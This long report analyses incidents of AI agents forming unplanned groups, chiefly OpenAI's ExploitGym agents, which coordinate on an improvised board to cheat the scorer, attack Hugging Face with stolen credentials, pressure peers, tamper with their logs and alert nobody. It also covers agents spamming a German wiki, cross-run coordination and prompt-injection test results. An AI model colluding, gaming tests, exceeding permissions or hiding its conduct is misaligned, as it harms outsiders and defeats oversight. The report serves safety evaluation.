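The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target program using one specified flaw. The test's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs, and an agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

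Each agent had its own sandbox, but all of them installed software through the same internal service. Their permission to install software also let them leave entries there that every other agent in the test could read, so in effect they had permission to write to one another. Checking one sandbox at a time could easily have missed this, as with the shared folder in the mail example.

On 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for help on a new message board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. Wu and colleagues asked how so many agents came to use the same board. The transcripts suggest that many found it independently while searching the same service for ways to cheat. An earlier board existed, but the new one soon became far more popular.

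The agents quickly worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They held back because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their logs and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, but agents spent days trying to fool it, and the attack on Hugging Face began largely as a search for information about how the scorer worked. The belief that logs were checked passed from agent to agent on the board, but agents could also have got it from the paper, so it is hard to say how far its spread was a cascade.

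### Coordinators and recruiters

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget joined the board. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Other agents led the Hugging Face attack, so the group didn't depend on a single coordinator.

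The successor also appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. An agent normally learns nothing from submitting its work, because its run then ends. With the board, one agent could submit and leave information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, however long it ran.

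Recruiters could be insistent. One agent had promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. The recruiter told it that its own score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". The agent reasoned that fairness required it to go ahead, and it apparently ran the experiment.

Agents that made such sacrifices often gave up less than it seems. Many volunteers thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, or were about to run out of budget. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared to run it on itself, decided the danger to its own task was too great, and removed it minutes before submitting. Still, Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents taking from the board without contributing, and many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks.

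### HOLD, VETO and other home-made rules

The agents developed rules for managing what they shared. They used a HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and a VETO to block a proposed action, and an "owner" was responsible for a particular resource or job.

In one team, only agent B was supposed to write one file to the shared storage. The file disappeared and B stopped answering. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D looked at how a teammate had handled a similar case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later thanked D for taking over.

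This is much better evidence of a norm than two agents choosing the same letter, because D evidently expected the others to care if it broke the rule. Another agent noticed many others ignoring a HOLD but still kept to it. A third was angry that something had changed despite its HOLD, and planned to reverse the change and post a VETO. But the rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, heard nothing and went ahead.

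The rules mostly helped the group cheat more efficiently, so its orderly conduct did not make it safer. An agent that found credentials for an outside service reasoned that it could test them because no HOLD applied. But a VETO could also prevent harm. When one agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to private data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

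Because the agents left such full records, the investigators could sometimes tell copying from independent invention. For example, one agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Other mailboxes followed. One agent inspected a new one minutes after it appeared and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the convention. So the models were inclined to invent mailboxes and also copied them, which the investigators could not have learned by counting mailboxes.

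Agents also responded to abuse of the board. After an accidental impersonation on 13 July, they began to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature, so the signature gave no protection in that case.

### Why agents joined the attack

Early on 11 July, one agent posted evidence of a working method, and participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. AI analysts labelled the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

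| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or other agents' records | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, only a minority of agents gave the group itself as a reason. The sudden rise could then be less a cascade than the result of hundreds of agents with the same problem learning of the same tool at about the same time. An evaluator could test this by giving some agents the tool without letting them see that others were using it.

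Peers influenced at least some agents. One acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anderson cautions that it is unclear how strong this influence was, because agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may have used their peers' example to justify what they were already inclined to do. He also reports that OpenAI blames part of the behaviour on training agents to work as subagents under an orchestrator, which may have taught them to defer to other agents.

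Ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did. One agent decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to use. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to report the problem but hadn't looked for one, and some raised their concerns on the board instead.

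The attack ended without the agents deciding to stop it. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

### Checking that the records were complete

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of which were fragments of files. The transcripts included the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

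Their best check was to draw 100 messages from the board at random and look for the agent that had written each. On the second visit, when they had only about 285 transcripts, this check suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that they had roughly 30% of it. OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they probably overrepresented the attackers. It then provided a larger set, selected by searching for use of the board.

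With the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and six more to a likely author, leaving one with no identifiable author. They conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, although some of those agents' transcripts have gaps. The sample supports a slightly weaker claim, because finding authors for 99 of 100 messages is compatible with a true share of about 95%. It is still more than enough to rule out another gap like the first one.

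### Errors of the AI analysts

No one could read all this in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of their mistakes went unnoticed for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. The first analyst didn't point out that the description was deceptive. The investigators then asked a second analyst to review the case. It suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change, but a judge that accepts the group's approval as permission can't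 reliably detect collusion.

Other results depended on how the investigators phrased the question. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. A general search for deception missed successful tampering that a more specific search later found in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. The specific search also missed a case the investigators knew about. All the tampering they found was small and obvious, but more skilful changes would have been harder to find.

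These errors weaken some findings more than others. The investigators could quote a HOLD or a VETO directly and trace messages to their authors. The finding that nobody alerted a person is less certain, because it holds only if the judge missed nothing. A single judge can miss the same kind of thing every time, as can the reviewers that are copies of one another. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. Repeating the most important searches with a different company's model would be a useful check.

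OpenAI set the dates, agreed the seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that some of their decisions about the text were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, but they stand by its conclusions. Questions out of scope included whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

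### Read-only agents on a German wiki

A few weeks before the attack, another group of agents had formed on the public internet. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by agents that were supposed to read the web but not write to it. Most of the posts were on a nearly abandoned German wiki. The agents signed with more than 3,700 names, many of which referred to OpenAI.

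The agents' task gave them a good reason to share information. Each agent had to answer a series of questions, usually five, with plenty of time for the first but sometimes only about a minute for each later one. Many agents received the same questions, so one that was further along could tell the others what was coming. The agents first posted useful links in late May. On 16 June they started to coordinate in large numbers, and they made about 13,000 edits in the next seven days.

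The wiki's administrator thought the pages were spam and tried to delete them. According to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, he removed about 100 a day while the agents created about 400. The agents also replaced the front page with their own links nine times, and he restored it each time. The posts stopped abruptly on 22 June, a day after people at OpenAI apparently began visiting the site.

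The evidence here is almost the reverse of METR's because anyone can read the posts, but the researchers who found them could not see the agents' reasoning. They can show that agents shared answers, but not why agents trusted one another or whether any had doubts. The number of names may also differ from the number of agents, since the researchers could not match names to transcripts as Wijk and colleagues did.

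OpenAI acknowledged the incident only after the researchers published their findings in September. NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki* reports that the company had known about the incident for weeks, and that it considers it misalignment and disputes that it was hacking. If outsiders had not come across the wiki, the incident might still not be public.

### Agents that coordinated across test runs

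On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in which agents could reach the real internet. According to Anderson's summary, an agent pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Agents also used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

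This coordination is a statistical problem as well as a safety problem. Evaluators treat runs as independent, but an agent that finds an account or a note from an earlier run belongs to a group that spans several runs. If one agent's note leads to misconduct in five later runs, a count of six bad runs overstates how often agents misbehave without help. Testers who give agents internet access therefore need to remove what each run leaves behind, or at least record which later runs found it.

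Groups of agents can also do harm when no agent sees the whole plan. Anderson describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to other Claude agents. People directed the agents, so the case is weak evidence about what agents do by themselves, but it shows that a monitor can fail if it judges each agent's work separately.

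### Does open communication spread misconduct or expose it?

Google DeepMind's agents had official channels, and 24 of the 38 that knew about the false proofs refused to use the trick and objected. On OpenAI's improvised board, over 90% of the established members joined the attack and no agent alerted a person. Official channels may make agents more honest, but these two incidents don't establish that.

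The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. DeepMind's agents came across the trick in a library they were supposed to use, whereas OpenAI's mostly found the board while already trying to cheat. The two groups also ran on different models. DeepMind had given its agents a way to complain, and some of OpenAI's agents saw no way to do so. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

In both groups, communication spread misconduct and also exposed it to other agents. OpenAI's agents corrected some of one another's factual mistakes. When one predicted from very little evidence that a wave of system resets was coming, others soon showed that it was wrong, which they could check by waiting. A false belief about whether the scorer read their logs was harder to check, and it survived. On the board, the agents were therefore better at correcting mistakes about the computer system than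 at questioning the group's purpose.

Exposure to other agents does little good unless a person also finds out. Clark argues that people can use the channels agents communicate through to watch for deception and perhaps intervene. An official board would make this easier, because its owner would know where to look. OpenAI's improvised board gave investigators an extraordinary record after the attack, but no one was reading it when doing so could have prevented anything. DeepMind's official complaint channel had the same weakness.

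A readable channel may also become less informative if developers train agents to avoid suspicious messages. Anderson warns that as long as bad behaviour earns rewards, adding a model to grade it could teach agents to hide it better. Agents with an official channel might also still build a secret one. OpenAI's agents already used several channels, although the main board probably carried most of their messages. To test whether an official channel makes a difference, an evaluator could give otherwise identical groups an official board that people read, an official board that nobody reads, or no board at all, and look for improvised channels in all three.

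### How often, and because of which permission?

The incidents show that agents can form groups that nobody planned, and that these groups can affect outsiders. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents OpenAI launched ended up on the main board. Over 90% of the board's established members joined the attack. Both percentages come from a single event in which the agents influenced one another, so neither reliably predicts what will happen in the next launch.

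Searches for other cases don't show how often such incidents occur either. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds were small, many lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company. Fortune (2026) reports activity both before and after the period covered by the original wiki report. Such searches are more likely to find agents that write in public and identify themselves as agents, and will miss groups that use a private service.

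The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) is useful partly because the agents it describes do not appear to have formed a group. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found edits by agents it attributes to OpenAI, almost all in areas meant for testing. Some agents also left notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had used its systems to coordinate, but their activity was difficult to attribute, so it may have missed some.

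Agents therefore need more than a place to write before they form a group. On the German wiki, many agents had the same questions. In the ExploitGym runs, several agents could have the same task, and those with impossible tasks were all trying to fool the same scorer. Perhaps shared problems, more than the ability to write, led agents that had been leaving scattered notes to form a group.

The July incident isn't enough to settle this, because too many conditions were present at once. The agents could write to a shared service and had found ways to reach the internet. Some could run for days, and many had tasks they could not complete honestly. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests and, according to Anderson, its monitoring systems. Removing the writable service would probably have stopped this board, but the agents found other places to exchange messages,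 so it might not have stopped the group. OpenAI had already replaced the service on 6 July, which erased an earlier board. The agents launched the next day had a new board within about a day.

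## What deployed agents are allowed to do, and what developers test

In OpenAI's July test, permission to install software also gave the agents a way to write to one another. An outsider would need to know what deployed agents may read, write and run to judge how many could form a group like that. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 widely used products as of 31 December 2025. They read public documents, wrote to the developers and tried to record 45 facts about each product. They did not test the agents, so the Index mostly shows granted permissions, and only those that companies chose to describe.

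### What the products' documents disclose

Every agent in the Index can change something outside its own text, because Staufer and colleagues included only products with write access. The products differ in when they ask a person first:

- Three command-line agents ask before sensitive steps such as editing a file or running a command.
- Four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.
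- Six business platforms run agents that start by themselves, for instance when an email arrives, and finish the task without anyone's involvement.

Permissions can also vary within a single product. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. An evaluator can therefore reproduce the permissions of a particular customer's agents in a test, but not those of Breeze as a whole.

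Twenty of the 30 products document a way to pause or stop an agent. Some business platforms only let the owner stop all the agents or withdraw the whole deployment. An owner who suspected one agent of spreading an error would then have to stop the others too, and might therefore act more slowly. Only nine products document a sandbox or similar isolation.

Six products, all business platforms, support the Agent-to-Agent protocol, a standard that lets agents from different makers exchange messages. Other products could also end up in a group, because agents that share a calendar or a repository can interact without a protocol. These agents may not recognise each other as AI. Staufer and colleagues found no default practice of telling people that they are dealing with an AI for 21 products, and six imitate an ordinary Chrome browser when they visit websites.

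Nearly all the products rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a customer who buys one vendor's agent to check the work of another's may be using the same model for both.

The documents contain the least information about safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight safety facts about each product and found no information for 135 of the 240 entries. Companies disclose no internal safety results for 25 products, and only four products have a safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The companies may have run tests that they didn't publish. All the companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments.

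Some of the missing tests would be hard for any one company to run. HubSpot, for example, can't foresee which data and tools a customer will connect to its agents, and the customer can't inspect the model. A realistic test of a group of agents built on such a platform would need both the platform company and the customer to take part.

### How often people say no

Requiring approval protects an agent's owner only if people sometimes refuse it. The best public figures are Anthropic's, for its coding agent Claude Code, which asked for approval by default until August 2026. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

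Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off. The company doesn't say how many requests the 97% covers or over what period. Most requests are probably for harmless commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands.

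A research company tested whether people notice a dangerous command by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

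The testers risked less than a developer at work would, because they were using someone else's test environment. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which should have made them more careful. The exact percentage may not apply to real offices, but the fall during a session probably does, since real sessions can involve hundreds of requests.

Many users also write standing rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule. Some rules allow any command, and many more allow any command that starts a Python program or something similar. A Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs, so a user who allows the agent to run Python has effectively allowed almost everything else.

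Anthropic reports 5% for rules allowing any command and another 43% for rules allowing Python, but does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. About 48% of active users had given the agent nearly unlimited power over their computers if the percentages cover everyone, and about 24% if they cover only those who wrote rules. Either share would be high enough that a test with a strict approver would not represent how people use the product.

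### Software in place of the approver

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each tool call. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. A program, rather than a person, increasingly approves the actions in the middle column of the permission set, "after a person approves".

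The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the testers' study. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the testers' study because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

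In the comment *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier beats tired humans but wants more independent confirmation. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a helper program before the tests. The helper steals the user's data, but its name looks harmless, so he doubts that any version of auto mode would catch it. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

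An agent's effective permissions can be broad. During a long session inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped Claude when it tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are bundles of programs running on a shared cluster of computers. Claude had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude would have been unable to do this if the classifier had not stopped it.

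No published test of auto mode involves a leak that takes two agents. In the earlier example of the customer's address, the classifier would probably let Agent A save its summary, since the folder is inside the company. To prevent the leak, it would have to block Agent B's email to the marketing agency. Anthropic has given the classifier rules about confidential information, so it might recognise a home address as confidential, but B's session would contain no sign that the text came from a customer's private mail. Running this example with the classifier on would take little effort and would show whether it blocks the email.

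### A million actions and no groups

Anthropic's February study also examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents made through its API. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, seemed irreversible. Claude assigned these labels, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share with a person involved is probably lower.

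People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. If companies mostly use groups of agents for complex work, those groups probably get less supervision than the overall average.

The data can't confirm this, because Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which requests come from the same agent session, let alone which agents work together. It also can't always distinguish real use from tests, or see later reviews in a customer's own systems. An action that is reversible for one agent may not be reversible for a group. For instance, deleting the AI Village's empty contact list would not have corrected the agents that had already seen it.

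No public source gives the proportion of deployed agents that work in groups or lists the resources they share. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* says that most current cases are teams of agents run by a single organisation. For example, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic used about 1,000 agents to turn a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The work took under 30 hours and used ten times as many agents as Google DeepMind's proof-writing test. Anthropic also says that a team of agents moved one of its important production services from Python to Rust. Both are the company's own accounts of successes, and neither states what the agents were able to delete.

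### What recent system cards add

A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, includes tests of the model as an agent in Claude Code and in control of a computer. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. This is a sensible way to learn what the model would do if those safeguards failed, but it doesn't reproduce the conditions in which customers use the agent.

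The Hugging Face attack influenced OpenAI's system cards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published less than two months after the attack, has a section on unintended communication between agents, including how the model engages with messages from outside agents. Another section covers whether the model declines to exploit a honeypot, a planted opportunity to cheat, during difficult ExploitGym problems. The card also covers whether the model obeys automatic permission checks. To forecast misbehaviour, OpenAI used a simulation of internal Codex traffic, which is closer to deployment than an invented task would be.

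These tests measure whether an agent will join a group it was not meant to be in. That was the problem in July, but a company that puts 30 agents in one repository wants them to read each other's messages. It needs to know whether they will approve each other's work without reviewing it, and an agent could do that and still pass every test of unauthorised contact.

Newer cards extend the same approach. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi lists a section of Anthropic's November card on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, where programmers download software. An agent that can publish there can affect people and agents it has never interacted with. OpenAI also published a card in November, for GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6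 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In a group, another agent may build on such a report without asking about the gaps.

OpenAI does use groups of models in one kind of test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), also from November, describes setting teams of the company's strongest models to attack its own research systems. The teams try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. This directly tests the weakness that the July agents exploited. It measures how well containment holds against a team told to break it, not how a team behaves when it has ordinary work and permission to cooperate.

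The UK's AI Security Institute also contributed to the GPT-6 Astra card by testing the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it.

### Permissions in one test, groups in another

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs comes closest to measuring the effect of a permission setting. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which a web page or other source contains hidden instructions, such as to send private data to an attacker. It ran each scenario ten times per model, in Claude Code and in Codex, with different permission modes.

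| Agent | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Automatic review | 5.83% |
| Claude Code, three models | Checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Code, three models | Auto mode | 0% |

In Codex, Full Access more than tripled the success rate of the same attacks on the same model. Chen and colleagues found that this mode mainly removes the need for consent, so the attack rates suggest that consent matters a good deal even when a program gives it.

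Auto mode's result of no successes in 720 attempts per model is less certain than it seems. If the ten attempts at each scenario tend to end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent trials, and a true success rate of up to about 4% would be compatible with that result. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated its automatic review, and that the test left out protections built into both companies' browser extensions.

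Set beside the tests of groups, this one has what they lack, and the reverse is also true:

| Published test | Agents | Did permissions vary? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, hidden instructions | One | Yes, two modes per product | 720 attempts per model and mode |
| Anthropic, dangerous command | One | Human or automatic approval | 1,053 sessions |
| Anthropic, contradictory orders | 3 | Not reported | 120 runs per model |
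| Anthropic, price-setting | 3–8 | With or without a private channel | Not reported |
| Anthropic, shared repository | 10–80 | Not reported | Number of repeats not reported |
| Google DeepMind, shared proofs | 100 | Not reported | Number of repeats not reported |

Researchers have varied what agents in a group may say to one another, by adding a secret channel or changing a message limit. They have seldom varied what the agents may do. The nearest example is the simulated hospital, where a coalition became much more dangerous if it included the agent in charge of supplies. For groups that do real work, several basic comparisons are missing from these tests:

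- the same group with and without the right to delete, merge or stop another agent's work
- the same group with a human approver who accepts nearly everything, with an automatic check, and with neither
- a group whose members each have narrow permissions but share a folder, compared with one whose members have separate folders
- a group that mixes models from several companies, since the conflict, repository and proof-writing tests each used one model at a time

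### The case for testing one agent first

Developers have good reasons to start by testing single agents, the most obvious being that testing large groups takes much more agent time. Anthropic's conflict experiment ran three agents for four hours, 120 times, for a total of 1,440 agent-hours per model. Running 80 agents in a repository for 12 hours takes 960 agent-hours, and repeating that 120 times would take 115,200. The time available between releases can also be short, as Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 only seven weeks apart.

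Cost is a weaker excuse for not testing groups of moderate size. The 45 agents that searched for security flaws used 27 million tokens. At the prices NDTV Profit gives for Fable 5.2 ($8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written), a run would cost between $216 and $1,080, if the token count includes everything the agents read. Even 120 such runs would cost at most about $130,000. Analyzing the logs can cost more than producing them. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits.

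A better argument for testing models individually is that the results are easier to compare. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a Russian-language news report on an OpenAI article, reports that the company uses fixed tests to compare generations of models, catch problems that return and check whether a repair worked. In a group, a new model's score also depends on its partners and on chance events early in the run. If a group of new models cheats more than a group of old ones, each new model might be slightly more prone to cheating, or one agent might have found a trick that the rest copied.

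OpenAI acknowledges that fixed tests cover only known risks and that models can learn to recognise them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. This awareness can make a model look worse as well as better. OpenAI found that models that reasoned more about being tested followed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. A high failure rate in an artificial test can therefore be as misleading as a low one, and adding more agents to the test removes neither error.

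The July attack is the best argument for caution about containment. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and relies heavily on sandboxes while it is unsure of a model's alignment. It widens a model's access in stages, with a safety review before each one. Giving a group of untested models real mailboxes and spending rights would mean granting access before the safety reviews.

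This justifies testing single agents first, but not stopping there. According to OpenAI, sandboxing provides less of the protection once a model reaches customers, and alignment and other controls have to provide more. Early tests therefore leave out the permissions that matter to customers. Evaluators can restore many of these permissions without using real mailboxes by giving agents full control over an isolated copy of a company's systems. OpenAI's warning that sandboxing alone isn't enough applies to that copy too, so someone would have to monitor it while the agents run.

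### Who pays for tests of groups

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) acknowledges that most safety evaluations examine models in isolation. It announced a funding call on 11 June 2026 with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The call, supported by Google.org, offers up to $10 million in total for realistic and repeatable test environments, such as virtual marketplaces, and for research on how groups of agents fail, how agents can identify one another and how people can monitor them.

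Applicants could ask for up to $300,000, or for between $300,000 and $1 million, for projects lasting one or two years. The fund could pay for ten projects of the largest size. Applications closed on 8 August, with decisions due in autumn 2026, so most projects are unlikely to finish before late 2027. By then, the models the researchers started with will probably be several generations old, so reusable test environments are a better investment than measurements of particular models.

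Companies may take part in a project but can't lead one. That gives researchers independence, but they may still need a company's help to find out what permissions its agents have and how often its staff approve the agents' requests.

The call also concentrates on agents with different owners. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects market forces to solve some of the other problems, and asks applicants to explain why commercial interests won't solve theirs. A business has reason to test whether its own agents will destroy its own code. It has less reason to publish the results, and even less to look for harm to outsiders, such as the harm to Hugging Face and the administrator of the German wiki. Both groups of agents in those incidents came from a single company.

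## How to design a group evaluation with deployment permissions

A company can test its own agents without waiting for the funded projects. Suppose a company that sells bookkeeping software has eight agents maintaining its code repository and its ticket system, where customers and staff report problems. Four agents from one developer, here called Alder, write code. Two of the four agents from another, Birch, review code, and the other two sort tickets and answer customers. The company worries that the reviewers will start approving changes without reading them, especially in the twelve hours before each weekly release, so each test run imitates those twelve hours.

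### Copying the permissions

| | Coding agents (4, Alder) | Reviewers (2, Birch) | Ticket agents (2, Birch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Repository, tickets, shared notes | Repository, tickets, shared notes | Tickets, customers' emails, shared notes |
| Write | Own branches, shared notes | Review comments, shared notes | Tickets, shared notes |
| Run | Tests and build | Tests | Nothing |
| Act without asking | Merge a change that a reviewer has approved; publish release notes | Approve or reject changes | Close tickets; reply to customers |
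| Ask a person first | Install a package | Delete a branch | Refund a customer |

The evaluator should copy this list from the live settings, because the products' documentation may describe only the defaults. The list should also include limits on message length, spending and requests per minute. Short messages helped cause the rule-breaking in the ten-task office experiment, and the lack of a request limit let agents flood Anthropic's job queue.

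The agents' instructions, memory files and model versions should also match those in deployment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, warns that changing a prompt's wording or adding a tool in effect means testing a different agent. It suggests trying rewordings with the same meaning to find out how much the group's behaviour depends on the exact wording. These rewordings should be tested in extra runs, and the main runs should use the company's own text even if it is badly written.

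The people who approve requests are harder to simulate. A simulated approver that accepts 95% of requests at random might match the company's average approval rate but would refuse the wrong ones. Reid and colleagues recommend adding known errors to the requests and counting how many the human overseers catch. The company could do this with its own staff for a few weeks, then build a simulated approver that misses the same kinds of error and takes as long to respond.

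### Testing effective permissions before the run

Before the first run, a script should log in as each agent and try every action on the list, including the forbidden ones. It should check each result from outside the agent's account. For instance, if the script gets an error when it tries to write to the main branch as a coding agent, it still has to check whether the branch changed.

Permission lists usually describe the intended way of doing something. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which a user asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's booking through an unsecured interface. The user had not asked for this, and the agent could not undo it. A script that used only the official booking tool would probably have missed the agent's ability to cancel other members' bookings.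 The company's script should therefore also contact the ticket system directly, as an agent with a command line could.

The evaluator then looks for routes that require two agents, for example by using Chen and colleagues' method. In this case, a customer's address could pass through the shared notes into the public release notes, much as an address leaked through the shared folder in the earlier mail example.

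Reid and colleagues advise giving every agent instance its own identity, so that people can tell which of several identical agents did something. But if the deployed agents share a login, testing them with separate logins would be less realistic, because agents on one account can often stop one another's programs. The evaluator can instead keep the shared login and have the network attach a hidden label to each agent's actions, which the agents can't see.

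The evaluator should repeat the script after each run, because an agent may have saved a password or left a program running, so the group can end with more effective permissions than it had at the start. Halfway through a practice run, the evaluator should also withdraw a permission, because some systems check permissions only when a task begins.

### Ordinary work and ordinary pressure

The agents should get real tickets from a busy month, with customers' details replaced by invented ones. The pressure should come from the work. A Friday deadline and more changes than two reviewers can comfortably read are enough, so the evaluators don't need to tell the agents to maximise anything.

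An experiment by Taraz and colleagues suggests that such pressure can be enough. They built a replica of a company's workspace on Slack, a messaging service, where agents had to divide up work on behalf of their employees. Two employees had privately refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them, but the project needed one of them to do so. Other agents pressed for reasons. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, yet 107 of the 135 open-weight agents that pursued their employee's preference not to work with the colleague gave false or misleading reasons.

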